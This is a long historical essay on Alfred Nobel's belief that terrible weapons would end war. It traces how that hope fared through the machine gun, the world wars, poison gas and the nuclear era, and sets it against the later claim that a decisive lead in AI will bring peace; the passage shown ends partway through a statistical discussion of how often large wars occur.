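# Alfred Nobel's hope that terrible weapons would end war, and the claim that decisive AI will bring peace

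## What Nobel said about terrible weapons and peace, 1876 to 1896

Alfred Nobel (1833–1896) was a Swedish chemist, inventor and industrialist who made a fortune from explosives and left most of it to fund the Nobel Prizes. He believed that weapons might one day become so destructive that nations would give up war. He expressed this belief most famously in a conversation with Bertha von Suttner (1843–1914), an Austrian novelist and peace campaigner who later received the peace prize. People later had the same hope for nuclear weapons, and some now expect a decisive lead in artificial intelligence to secure peace.

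Nobel's famous remark is about peace that might hold because each side can destroy the other. People often confuse this with peace that might hold because one side is so far ahead that no rival can resist it.

### An explosives maker with a late arms business

Nobel's main product, dynamite, was a tool for builders and miners. Nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive that the Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero discovered in 1847, was powerful but dangerously hard to control. Nobel soaked it into a porous earth called kieselguhr to make a paste. Workers could shape the paste into rods and carry them safely, and only a blasting cap would set them off. Frängsmyr (1996), in *Alfred Nobel*, dates the dynamite patents to 1867 and names the St Gotthard tunnel through the Swiss Alps among the works that relied on dynamite.

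Armies were not the customers Nobel had in mind at first. His German biographer Kant (1986), in *Alfred Nobel*, reports that in 1866 he let a Colonel Shaffner have the military use of his American nitroglycerine patents for one dollar, since he neither believed in such a use nor took an interest in it. Some said that German forces used dynamite against France in 1870, but Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, treats that as hearsay. (Peter Nobel, a former head of the Swedish Red Cross, descends from Alfred's brother Ludvig.)

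Nobel moved into the military business later. In 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a powder that was much stronger than the old kind and produced almost none of the smoke that used to blind soldiers in battle. In 1894 he bought the Bofors gun works in Sweden. According to Peter Nobel, Alfred wanted a better place to test explosives and guns than his home in San Remo, and thought that a country with a national defence needed its own arms industry. He expected Bofors to compete with English and German firms. He also despised other arms makers, and wished in a letter that some new Mephisto would "enrich hell with these evildoers". He apparently thought that being an inventor made him different from them.

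### Paris, 1876, and Zurich, 1892

When Suttner first met Nobel, she was still Countess Bertha Kinsky, thirty-two years old and in love with a son of the Suttner family, in whose house she lived. The family disapproved. She answered a newspaper advertisement for a secretary and household manager, placed by a rich gentleman in Paris who turned out to be Nobel. She stayed little more than a week before going back to Vienna to marry the Suttners' son.

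Bertha von Suttner's memoirs describe Nobel as a melancholy, sarcastic man who could spare her only an hour or two a day because he was busy with a new invention. In one of their talks, he told her he wished he could produce a substance or a machine "of such frightful efficacy for wholesale devastation" that wars would become impossible.

This was a wish for something that did not exist. Dynamite had been on the market for about nine years, and Nobel was evidently not claiming that it would end war. He also did not say who would own the machine. If only one state owned it, that state would have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or disarm every rival, and any peace that followed would be on its terms. Peace would instead rest on shared fear if every state owned one.

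In August 1892, Suttner was at a peace congress in Bern when a waiter brought her Nobel's card. He told her that he had come "incognito" and wanted only to learn what the movement had done so far, not to take part or meet anyone. He invited her and her husband to Zurich and left the same evening. There he joined the Austrian Peace Society with a gift of two thousand francs. Suttner told him that he had given the money out of kindness, not conviction. He replied that he had no doubts about the justice of the cause, only about whether anyone could achieve it, and that he did not yet know how her societies and congresses planned to do so.

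Nobel made his famous remark on an outing during the same visit. Suttner was admiring the villas around the city, and Nobel said that silkworms had spun them all. She answered that dynamite factories were perhaps more profitable than silk mills, and less innocent. Nobel replied that perhaps his factories would "put an end to war even sooner than your Congresses". He added that once two army corps (formations of tens of thousands of men) could annihilate each other in a second, all civilised nations would probably recoil in horror and disband their troops.

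Nobel was replying to a friend who had just teased him about his trade, and he qualified the remark with "perhaps" and "probably." The remark is also clearer than his 1876 wish on the most important point, which is that the destruction must be mutual. His condition for peace here is that each army corps can destroy the other at once, so neither side dares to fight.

### One witness, and many retellings

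Both remarks rest on Suttner's word. Her memoirs appeared in 1909, thirty-three years after the Paris conversation and seventeen after the one in Zurich. She kept a diary in 1892 and says she copied into it a remark that a Swiss politician made on the excursion from Bern, but she does not say she did the same with Nobel's words. Peter Nobel introduces the Zurich remark as something that Alfred "is said to have told her". His own English version ends with the question whether civilised nations would not shrink back, while the usual translation ends with a prediction that they will.

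There are still reasons to trust the substance of what Suttner reports. She writes that she promised in Zurich to send Nobel her peace review, and the catalogue of his library by Erlandsson (1997), in *Alfred Nobel's Private Library, Björkborn*, supports this by listing issues from 1892 to 1894 and from 1896. Peter Nobel also states that Alfred often wrote in his letters to her that he believed in the deterrent effect of modern weapons, although he quotes no letter that does so. Nobel very likely held this belief, but the exact wording is Suttner's, and most English readers know it through a translation from her German.

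Later writers have been less careful with the Zurich remark. National Geographic (2017) introduces it with "He once wrote to von Suttner", which makes a remembered conversation look like a documented letter. Some retellings date it to 1890, two years before the meeting. The quotation site Quotewise, on its page *Alfred Nobel*, has another version: "My dynamite will sooner lead to peace than a thousand world conventions." Its origin is unclear, but it is probably a loose paraphrase that somebody later put in quotation marks, because it follows the Zurich remark almost point for point, with dynamite in place of the factories, conventions in place of the congresses and "one instant" in place of the second. These changes distort the remark by dropping the "perhaps" and turning a guess about some future weapon into a boast about a product already on sale.

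### Why mutual annihilation might stop a war

Nobel never spelled out his reasoning, but his remark holds only if several things are true. Each side must have the weapon and be unable to stop the other from using it. Both governments must know this, and they must care more about the destruction of their own forces than about what they could win in a war. Then neither attacks, because each expects to lose more than it would gain. Preventing attacks this way is called deterrence.

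A toy calculation shows where the argument is strong and where it can fail. Suppose that a state attacks if

p × G > q × C

where p is its chance of winning, G is what it would gain, q is the chance that it suffers ruin, and C is the cost of that ruin. The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary.

| Situation | p × G | q × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weapons (C = 10) | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Attacks |
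| Terrible weapons (C = 100) | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Deterred |
| Terrible weapons, and the attacker trusts in a swift blow (q = 0.05) | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Attacks |

Nobel's hope corresponds to the move from the top row to the middle one, where ruin is ten times worse and a war that looked slightly profitable becomes absurd. In the bottom row the weapons are just as terrible, but the attacker believes it can make a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's means of retaliation before they can be used. Destructiveness deters attackers only if they expect to suffer it, so a government that wrongly thinks its surprise will work has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Nobel's picture of two armies that vanish together in a second does not allow for one of them firing first, yet a weapon that powerful might tempt a government to try.

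Another difficulty is that Nobel expected nations to disband their troops once war became suicidal, but the fear of such a war depends on forces ready to strike back. If every state sent its soldiers home and scrapped its weapons, q would fall towards zero for the first state to rearm. Deterrence of this kind can perhaps keep armies idle, but it gives governments no reason to abolish them.

Nobel's opinion of the public is also hard to reconcile with his prediction. He told Suttner in September 1891, in a letter that Peter Nobel prints, that ninety-nine French readers in a hundred were "chauvinistically mad". He thought the French government was almost in its senses, but the people were drunk on success and vanity. A nation in that state may not carefully weigh the ruin of war against the possible gains.

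### Bacteria and the civilians at home

In the Zurich remark, only soldiers die. A government might accept the loss of an army corps, particularly if the people who choose war are nowhere near it. In a bleaker remark that Kant attributes to him, Nobel reportedly told the French arms manufacturer E. Schneider junior in 1890 that deadlier and more precise weapons would not secure peace, because explosives were too limited in their effect. War had to threaten civilians at home with destruction as well as soldiers at the front. He is supposed to have said that if the sword of Damocles hung over everybody, for example in the form of bacteriological weapons, all fighting would stop very quickly.

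In terms of the toy calculation, Nobel was asking for a larger C that would fall on the people who decide and on those who cheer them on. If he did say it, he already thought two years before Zurich that the explosives from his own factories were inadequate for this, which makes the boast about dynamite and the thousand conventions even harder to believe.

It is unclear whether Nobel said this. Kant gives page references for the Nobel quotations before and after the remark but none for the remark itself, which he describes only as handed down. Much the same speech about Damocles and bacteria appeared well before Kant's book in *Peace, Perfect Peace!* (1955), a socialist article signed "Horatio", which took it from Egon Larsen's popular book *Men Who Shaped the Future*. In Larsen's version, Nobel speaks to Suttner in Zurich, and the wish from Paris, the army corps and the bacteria all come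 up in a single conversation. Larsen also has Suttner reply that each side would try to annihilate the enemy first. Her memoirs record no answer to the Zurich remark and don't mention bacteria. The article also misdates a letter of January 1893 to November 1895.

The two versions disagree about the listener and the year, and neither can be traced to a letter or a named witness, so the remark is weak evidence. Kant nevertheless relies on it when he writes that Nobel spent his last years working towards such a weapon and bought Bofors partly for that reason. He cites no document for this, and the more ordinary motives that Peter Nobel gives are enough to explain the purchase.

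### A plan for joint action against aggressors

Nobel also thought about how states might organise peace, and the evidence for this is better than for his hopes about weapons because much of it is in his own letters. In the autumn of 1891 Suttner asked him for money for peace propaganda. He sent some, but wrote in a French letter, which Peter Nobel reproduces, that the movement lacked a programme and that wishes alone did not secure peace. He thought that demanding disarmament made one look almost ridiculous, and that demanding a court of arbitration at once ran into a thousand prejudices. He advised the movement to begin with something more modest that well-meaning governments could accept.

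One such step was a compulsory armistice. If two governments quarrelled, they would have to wait before fighting, and Nobel thought that nine times out of ten they would calm down in the meantime. Gradual disarmament could follow. The armistice would work by slowing a crisis down, unlike a terrible weapon that could annihilate in a second and leave no time to think.

After the Bern congress Nobel hired Aristarchi Bey, a former Turkish diplomat, to keep him informed about the peace movement and to support it in the press. Under Aristarchi's influence, Nobel sketched a "League of Peoples" and turned against an international tribunal, arguing that somebody would need armed forces to enforce its judgments. Suttner was unimpressed and answered that his Turkish friend's doubts were well known to "peace professionals". Nobel ended Aristarchi's contract after a year.

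Nobel set out his plan most clearly in a letter to Suttner of 7 January 1893, a few months after the talk in Zurich. She printed it in her memoirs, and the Nobel Prize organisation shows a picture of it on its page *Bertha von Suttner*. Nobel proposed a prize for whoever did most to bring Europe towards peace, to be given every five years and six times in all. If thirty years were not enough to reform the existing system, he wrote, Europe would fall back into barbarism. He wanted all states to agree to turn together "against the first aggressor", so that even the most quarrelsome state would have to go to a tribunal or keep quiet. He was not calling for disarmament, which could only come slowly, or even for compulsory arbitration. His model was the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. If it included every state instead of three, he thought, peace would last for centuries.

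The modern name for this is collective security, an agreement by which all states act together against whichever state attacks first. It needs no new weapon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prospect of fighting everyone cuts the attacker's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2. Its expected gain drops from 6 to 2, which is less than the expected loss of 5 both with ordinary weapons and in the swift-blow case, so it no longer has reason to attack in either. But an attacker that expects the other states to stand aside will put its chances back at 0.6 and go ahead, and Nobel proposes no way in his letter to make sure that they keep their word.

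He also kept changing his mind about courts. An earlier will, dated 14 March 1893, asked the Swedish Academy of Sciences to give particular consideration to people who fought the prejudice against a European peace tribunal. The final will of 27 November 1895 does not mention a tribunal. It gives a fifth of the yearly income from his fortune to whoever has done the most or the best work for fraternity between nations, for abolishing or reducing standing armies, and for holding and promoting peace congresses. Only three years earlier, in Zurich, he had needled Suttner about such congresses.

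### The "merchant of death"

A popular story says Alfred Nobel founded his prizes out of guilt, but *Between Research and Responsibility* (Sachs, 2024) reports that nobody has found the newspaper headline at the center of it. In the story, Ludvig Nobel died in Cannes in 1888, and a French newspaper mistook him for his brother Alfred and announced that the "merchant of death" was dead. Horrified, Alfred changed his will. Sachs traces the story to biographies by Nicholas Halasz (1959) and Kenne Fant (1991). *Le Figaro* did print a premature notice of Alfred's death, but with a much milder insult, calling him a man who could "not very easily pass for a benefactor of humanity". Sachs makes errors elsewhere, such as naming Suttner as the first peace prize winner (Henry Dunant and Frédéric Passy shared it in 1901), so his account should not be treated as conclusive.

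*Alfred Nobel's historic prizes may have resulted from an erroneous obituary*, in Inventors Digest, reports that historians disagree about the obituary's influence, and quotes Fant's claim that Nobel became obsessed with his posthumous reputation. The mistaken obituary was real, but its effect on Nobel's will, written seven years later, is conjecture. When Nobel described the peace prize to Suttner in 1893, he talked about alliances and aggressors and did not mention his own reputation.

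Peter Nobel finds no evidence that Alfred Nobel had a bad conscience, and concludes that nobody can therefore be sure whether he had one. Kant is more confident and rejects atonement as contrary to everything Nobel believed, though he concedes that Nobel left no written explanation of the will's terms. Evan Andrews, writing for History.com, sees little remorse in Nobel about his arms business. The dates fit that reading, since Nobel bought a gun works in 1894, after proposing the peace prize in January 1893 and before signing the final will in 1895.

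## Why deadlier weapons did not prevent the world wars

Like Nobel, Richard Gatling gave a humane explanation for his work on weapons. Gatling, an American inventor with a medical degree, patented a hand-cranked gun with six revolving barrels in 1862, during the American Civil War. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) quotes an 1877 letter in which he explained why. He had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the front and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of illness. He thought that if a gun let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred", countries could manage without large armies, and far fewer men would face bullets and disease.

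Nobel hoped that fear would stop wars, whereas Gatling expected wars to continue with fewer soldiers. Gatling's argument works only if an army wants a fixed amount of firepower and sends soldiers home once a gun can replace them. An army whose enemy has the same gun will probably keep its soldiers and buy the guns too. Gatling made this more likely by offering his gun to almost anyone who would pay. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, his records show that he was after profit, though he said all his life that compassion had come first.

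Hiram Maxim, an American working in London, built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884, and his motives were plainer. According to American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim* (2025), an acquaintance advised him to get rich by helping Europeans to "cut each other's throats with greater facility". Other people thought his guns would promote peace. The New York Times called them "peace-producing and peace-retaining terrors" in 1897, reasoning that rulers now thought harder about the outcome of a war before entering it (LaFrance, *People Thought Machine Guns Might Prevent Wars*, 2016).

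A year later British forces used Maxims and modern rifles to slaughter a Sudanese army at Omdurman. The Sudanese had nothing comparable, so the guns made fighting less dangerous for the British and gave them a decisive advantage, which they used to conquer the country.

### Bloch's unwinnable war

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier also known as Jean de Bloch, spent about ten years on a six-volume study of modern warfare. In *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, he argued that war between the great powers had become impossible. The English edition of 1899 opens with conversations between Bloch and the British journalist William Stead, in Stead's free rendering. Bloch meant a war between the two great European alliances, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia, and not colonial campaigns or "frontier brawls".

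Ivan Bloch began by arguing that new rifles would force soldiers to dig trenches. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, the bullet flew flat and killed at a mile, and smokeless powder left the battlefield visible. He said a hundred men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed the last 300 yards. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle," he told the journalist W. T. Stead. He expected the trenches to be separated by a belt a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive.

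Bloch predicted that neither side could win a decisive battle, so ten million men would face each other while industry stopped and food ran short. In his view, the future of war was "not fighting, but famine", followed by bankruptcy and the collapse of the social order. In the earlier toy calculation, this means a smaller chance of winning and a greater loss from ruin. But Bloch expected ruin to come slowly, with armies surviving for years as the countries behind them fell apart, whereas Nobel imagined two army corps destroyed in a second.

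When Stead pressed him, Bloch conceded that nations might still go to war, and he expected terrible slaughter until they learned better. War was impossible, he said, "except at the price of suicide". Stead mentioned that the writer Rudyard Kipling was counting on a machine that would kill half the combatants in every battle, after which war would stop by itself. Bloch agreed with the idea but thought the bloodshed would come first.

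People in authority knew about Bloch's work. A council of Russian military experts found some mistakes in it but recommended it for all staff officers. The Spectator, reviewing the English edition in November 1899, saw no reason to doubt his estimate that the rifle of the future would be forty times as effective as the French rifle of 1870. Bloch told Stead that officers generally accepted his facts but not his conclusion, which would have put them out of work.

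An essay in The Catholic Thing's *Fear of war machines* (2013) also objects on moral grounds that the "Bloch theory" keeps the machinery of war and hangs it over humanity to frighten people out of fighting for any cause at all. The same objection applies to Nobel's hope that nations would disband their troops.

### Suttner's warning about aircraft

Bertha von Suttner took Bloch's argument seriously and helped to open his museum of war and peace in Lucerne in 1902, according to the peace historian van den Dungen. In her 1912 pamphlet about a newer weapon, the aircraft, *The Barbarization of the Sky*, she recalled that inventors of airships and flying machines used to ask the peace movement for money. They promised that flight would end war because nobody could build a fortress or a customs house in the air. The peace movement had no money, and only the war ministries could pay. In 1911 Italy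 began dropping bombs on its enemies near Tripoli.

Suttner reduced military thinking to two rules. An army must use every new technique, the more destructive the better, and it must copy whatever the other side does and if possible outdo it. Neither rule requires an army to ask where following it will lead. She quoted a French newspaper story in which fifty French aircraft destroy a German army in a mountain pass, after which war is impossible. The peace in that story depends on one side making an attack that the other cannot resist. She also quoted another French paper's warning that German aircraft could drop ten tonnes of explosives on Paris within half an hour. Suttner thought the warning was meant to raise money for more French aircraft.

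She had not quite given up the old hope herself. She wrote that opponents of war naturally expected the cauldron to burst if governments kept heating it, but that civilisation might burst with it. She wanted the powers to renew the five-year ban on aerial bombing they had agreed in 1899. Her pamphlet also reprints an appeal in which some 300 prominent British people answered those who saw air war as a blessing in disguise. The signatories wrote that such optimists underestimated how well human beings adapt to any form of terror.

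Suttner died in June 1914. The peace movement had planned a congress in her honour in Vienna that September, but by then Europe was at war.

### Shells, trenches and nine million dead

Between nine and ten million soldiers died in the First World War, by most historians' estimates. Artillery did more damage than the machine guns that had impressed the New York Times. The British official medical history, which T. J. Mitchell and G. M. Smith published in 1931, gives the causes of wounds for about 212,000 British soldiers. Shells and mortar bombs caused 58.5 per cent of the wounds, bullets 39 per cent, grenades about 2 per cent and bayonets 0.3 per cent. These figures cover only wounds, and only in one army, but they make it very hard to believe a Colonel Chinn's claim, repeated in American Heritage, that machine guns caused 92 per cent of all casualties.

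British factories made about half a million shells in 1914 and about 76 million in 1917. British guns on the Western Front fired about 170 million rounds during the war.

Very little of the explosive used in the world wars was dynamite. The shock of firing a gun could set dynamite off inside the barrel, so armies kept it mainly for demolition and digging. They filled their shells with more stable explosives such as TNT and picric acid, neither of which Nobel invented. His chemistry mattered more in the propellants, which drive a shell or bullet out of the gun. The British propellant, cordite, contained nitroglycerine and guncotton and was so similar to Nobel's own propellant, ballistite, that his company sued, and lost in 1895.

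Bloch's forecasts were good on the battlefield and less good on how the war would end.

| Bloch's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Everybody entrenches, and attackers cannot cross the belt of fire | By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the Swiss border to the sea, and neither side broke through in the west for more than three years |
| The bayonet is out of date | Bayonets caused 0.3 per cent of the British wounds in the official sample |
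| Ammunition will not run out | The main armies ran short of shells within months, until their factories caught up |
| War brings famine, bankruptcy and social collapse | Hunger and revolution helped to bring down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires, but Britain and France held together |
| Nobody can win a decisive victory | Germany asked for an armistice in 1918 as its front gave way |

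He was right about the spade. *The Great War* (2016), in the bulletin of the German Historical Institute London, describes the fighting in nearly his words, calling the spade "as important as the gun".

### Why nobody was deterred in 1914

The weapons of 1914 could not destroy an army in a second. Nine and a half million deaths over more than four years come to about six thousand a day, and on any given day a government could hope that the next offensive would justify the earlier ones. *Warfare of the Future*, published in the Electrical Experimenter in 1915, concluded that the weapons were still too weak. It predicted that war would continue until somebody invented a machine that could annihilate one or several army corps at a stroke, which was the same condition Nobel had set.

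Armies also adapted to the new firepower. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, while the armies were still moving in the open. Trenches protected men from much of the fire, and attackers later adapted too, with tanks and better-aimed artillery. These adaptations help to explain why the war lasted so long. They explain less about why governments started it, since governments made that choice before they had seen what the weapons would do.

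Many of Europe's leaders expected to win quickly, a lesson they had wrongly drawn from the Battle of Omdurman. Cavanaugh, an American officer, quotes the historian Adam Hochschild's view that they preferred to look at battles "where victory was swift and the enemy had little firepower". But Lord Kitchener, who became Britain's war minister in August 1914, expected the war to last at least three years, and the historian Stig Förster has argued that senior German staff officers privately doubted it would be short.

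The German officers' doubts make the fear of waiting more important. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its rearmament within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. He was arguing for preventive war, a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A government that thinks this way has already ruled out peace. It is comparing a terrible war in 1914 with a worse one in 1917, so warning it that war is ruinous does little to deter it.

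Alliances and railway timetables made the move to war in 1914 harder to stop. Germany had to fight both France and Russia if it fought either, so its plan was to defeat France before Russia was ready. *The Great War* counts about 2,150 trains over one bridge in Cologne between 2 and 18 August, or roughly one every eleven minutes. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could march only against Russia, Moltke told him that nobody could improvise such a change. A. J. P. Taylor later called the result a war by timetable. Critics answer that politicians had approved these plans and chose when to start them.

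The men who decided on war did not expect to die in it, but this only partly explains why deadlier weapons failed to deter them. Nobel reportedly wanted a weapon that would threaten civilians at home because leaders felt safe from the fighting. Yet rulers did suffer personally from the First World War. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, lost his eldest son in 1914, the British prime minister, Asquith, lost his in 1916, and three emperors lost their thrones. The rulers had not foreseen such losses clearly enough to be deterred by them.

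Historians still disagree about who was most responsible for the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders accepted the risk of a general war, and in part wanted one, because they hoped to make Germany a world power. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility across several governments whose leaders did not understand where their actions were leading. Deterrence failed on Fischer's account because one government thought the possible gain worth the risk, and on Clark's because no government believed its own next step would lead to general war. On either view, the evidence seems strong that leaders feared waiting and were overconfident, and more destructive weapons remove neither problem.

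### Bombers, and a machine for defence

After 1918, some people placed the same hope in aircraft and poison gas. *Making War Too Terrible* (1934), a newspaper item, suggested that war might become so destructive that no nation would dare to begin one. It also repeated reports that new weapons could end a war in a day, with victory "depending upon the suddenness of the attack". The second claim undermines the first, because a nation that expects a sudden attack to bring victory has a reason to strike first.

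Nikola Tesla, the inventor whose work made long-distance electric power practical, had once believed, like other inventors, that more destructive weapons could stop war, "but I found that I was mistaken", he said in *Liberty* magazine in February 1935 (some copies carry the date 1937). He had underestimated people's combative instinct, which he thought would take more than a century to breed out. The article, *A Machine to End War* by Tesla and Viereck, proposed a defensive machine instead. A large power plant would fire a stream of tiny particles and destroy any army or aircraft within 200 miles. If every country had one, he argued, no attack could succeed and war would have no purpose.

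Tesla's argument is more careful than Nobel's remark. Tesla wanted to take away the attacker's chance of winning, which does not require anyone to fear annihilation. He also saw that his plan depended on every nation having the machine. A country that alone had such a shield could attack its neighbours without fearing retaliation. The device was also only "chiefly" for defence, since Tesla admitted that battleships could carry some of the equipment. Distillations, a science history magazine, notes that he never gave much proof that it worked.

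Governments took the bomber seriously. Stanley Baldwin told the British Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and in 1937 British planners feared that sixty days of bombing could kill 600,000 people. Air raids killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. This exaggerated fear should have strengthened deterrence.

Fear of air attack mostly restrained Britain and France rather than Germany, and was one reason they gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Hitler wanted conquest in the east, and in 1939 he expected them to give way again over Poland. His pact with the Soviet Union that August removed the immediate danger of a war on two fronts. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that Germany's rivals were also rearming faster than it could, so waiting looked worse to Hitler than fighting, much as it had to Moltke in 1914. A.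 J. P. Taylor thought that Hitler was mainly an opportunist who misjudged how Britain and France would respond, but most later historians give more weight to his plans for conquest.

Collective security did not prevent war either. The League of Nations, which the victors of 1918 had founded, resembled the general alliance that Nobel described to Suttner in 1893. But its members did not force Japan out of Manchuria after 1931, and their half-hearted sanctions did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia, so an aggressor could reasonably expect other countries to stand aside.

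Once bombs fell on cities, people largely adapted, as the British signatories had predicted in 1912. Londoners lived through months of raids in 1940 and 1941, and German factories kept producing for years under much heavier bombing.

### Why armies held back their gas

Poison gas provides the best evidence for deterrence in this period. Armies on both sides had used it heavily in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had large stocks but hardly used any against each other on the battlefield.

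Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Russians. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything its enemies had, but Otto Ambros, a German industrial chemist, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. He was wrong, but his mistake may have deterred Hitler. When Churchill asked in 1944 about using gas, his military advisers warned against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas.

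Armies may have had reasons other than fear of retaliation for not using gas. Gas was awkward in a war of movement, because an advancing army would have to cross the ground it had poisoned. The German army relied on horses, which were hard to protect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and many officers disliked gas anyway. These motives are hard to separate, but the cases in which gas was used support the retaliation explanation. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany murdered defenceless prisoners with it on an enormous scale.

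Even if fear of retaliation was the main reason armies held back gas, it only kept one weapon out of battles that were already under way. A general could give up gas and still hope to win with tanks, aircraft and ordinary shells, but Hitler could not have given up war in 1939 without also giving up the conquests he wanted.

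## Whether nuclear weapons proved Nobel right

The world wars may be a poor test of Nobel's idea, because the two sides in 1914 and 1939 could not annihilate each other almost at once. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to having that ability in the 1960s, when both had nuclear missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Planners call such forces survivable, because either country could suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the other. The two countries never fought a full-scale war against each other, so on this view Nobel was right about the effect of such weapons but expected it too soon.

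This is probably the best defence of Nobel, but the dates don't fit it well. The Long Peace, the period without direct, full-scale war between the great powers, began in 1945, about twenty years before both superpowers had survivable forces, and for the first four of those years only one state had the bomb.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb warned before Hiroshima that the American lead would be short. In June 1945, seven of them at a Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report for the government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that the basic physics was common knowledge and that no country could monopolize the world's uranium. Without international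 control, they warned, an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues also thought the United States could not stay safe by building more and better bombs than anyone else. A rival afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be tempted to strike suddenly, especially if it suspected American intentions. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter the country's industry and the people of its big cities. They wanted the government to show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then to offer to give it up.

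The government did try for international control after the war. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by an official committee in March 1946, accepted that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and proposed an international agency to control the dangerous parts of atomic industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto the punishment of states that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and in December it refused to endorse the plan. Baruch's terms may have made agreement harder, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he would probably have continued it anyway.

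Others wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He hoped it would give way but was prepared for it to refuse. Some American officers favoured preventive war outright, for much the same reasons as Moltke in 1914. President Truman's government rejected the idea.

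The United States also did not yet have a decisive advantage when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves bring surrender.

Stalin was willing to confront the United States even while it alone had atomic bombs. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to Britain, but these planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft flew food and coal into the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet pilots harassed the transports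 but did not shoot them down.

The American nuclear monopoly did not deter the Berlin blockade, though it may have stopped Stalin from going further. The airlift's success and both sides' reluctance to start another war would explain the outcome about as well. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, argues more broadly that these weapons are poor tools of coercion, partly because they have limited use for conquest.

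These four years are the closest thing in history to a test of peace through one side's decisive advantage. No great war broke out, but the Soviet Union did not submit, and it spent the time building its own bomb. Believers in decisive advantage can fairly object that fifty bombs and a reluctant president made the test weak. But a stronger test would have required a president ready to threaten or fight a preventive war before the lead ended.

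### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis introduced the term "long peace" in 1986. He gave several reasons for the peace, including that a world with only two leading powers was fairly simple to manage and that spy satellites made surprise attacks harder. He also thought that nuclear weapons had made leaders on both sides more cautious, because they could see where escalation would end.

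In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world safer. Governments start ordinary wars because they hope to win with bearable losses, and they often misjudge their chances, as several did in 1914. Waltz thought nuclear weapons left little room for this mistake, because even a leader who calculates badly can see that a few surviving warheads would do more harm than any conquest is worth. In the toy calculation from the first section, a swift attack was worthwhile because the attacker put its chance of ruin at only 0.05. If the harm from ruin rises from 100 to 10,000, a chance of 0.001 is enough to deter the attack, because the expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 exceeds the expected gain of 6. The argument still fails if a government believes a first strike would succeed, and AI has revived that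 fear.

John Mueller, another political scientist, replied in 1988 that the bomb was probably not needed to keep the peace. The superpowers had won the Second World War and were fairly content with the results. Soviet leaders expected capitalism to fall through revolution, so they had little need to invade Western Europe, and everyone remembered how destructive the last war had been. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumps from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor window. The higher jump is more horrible to think about, but people who are reasonably content with life avoid both.

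Waltz and Mueller agree that leaders feared a third world war, but disagree about whether they would have feared one without nuclear weapons enough to avoid it. Hitler went to war in 1939 despite Europe's memory of the First World War, though Mueller treats him as a rare exception. Mueller can explain the first twenty years of the Long Peace more easily than anyone who relies on mutual annihilation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives Waltz and Gaddis some support, since John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both drew back from a war that they feared would become nuclear, although the dispute itself was about nuclear missiles.

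### How long a peace has to last

The Long Peace may also need less explaining than it seems to. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) describes a test he first published in 2018. He used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called the deadliest quarter, those with 26,625 or more, "large".

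| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

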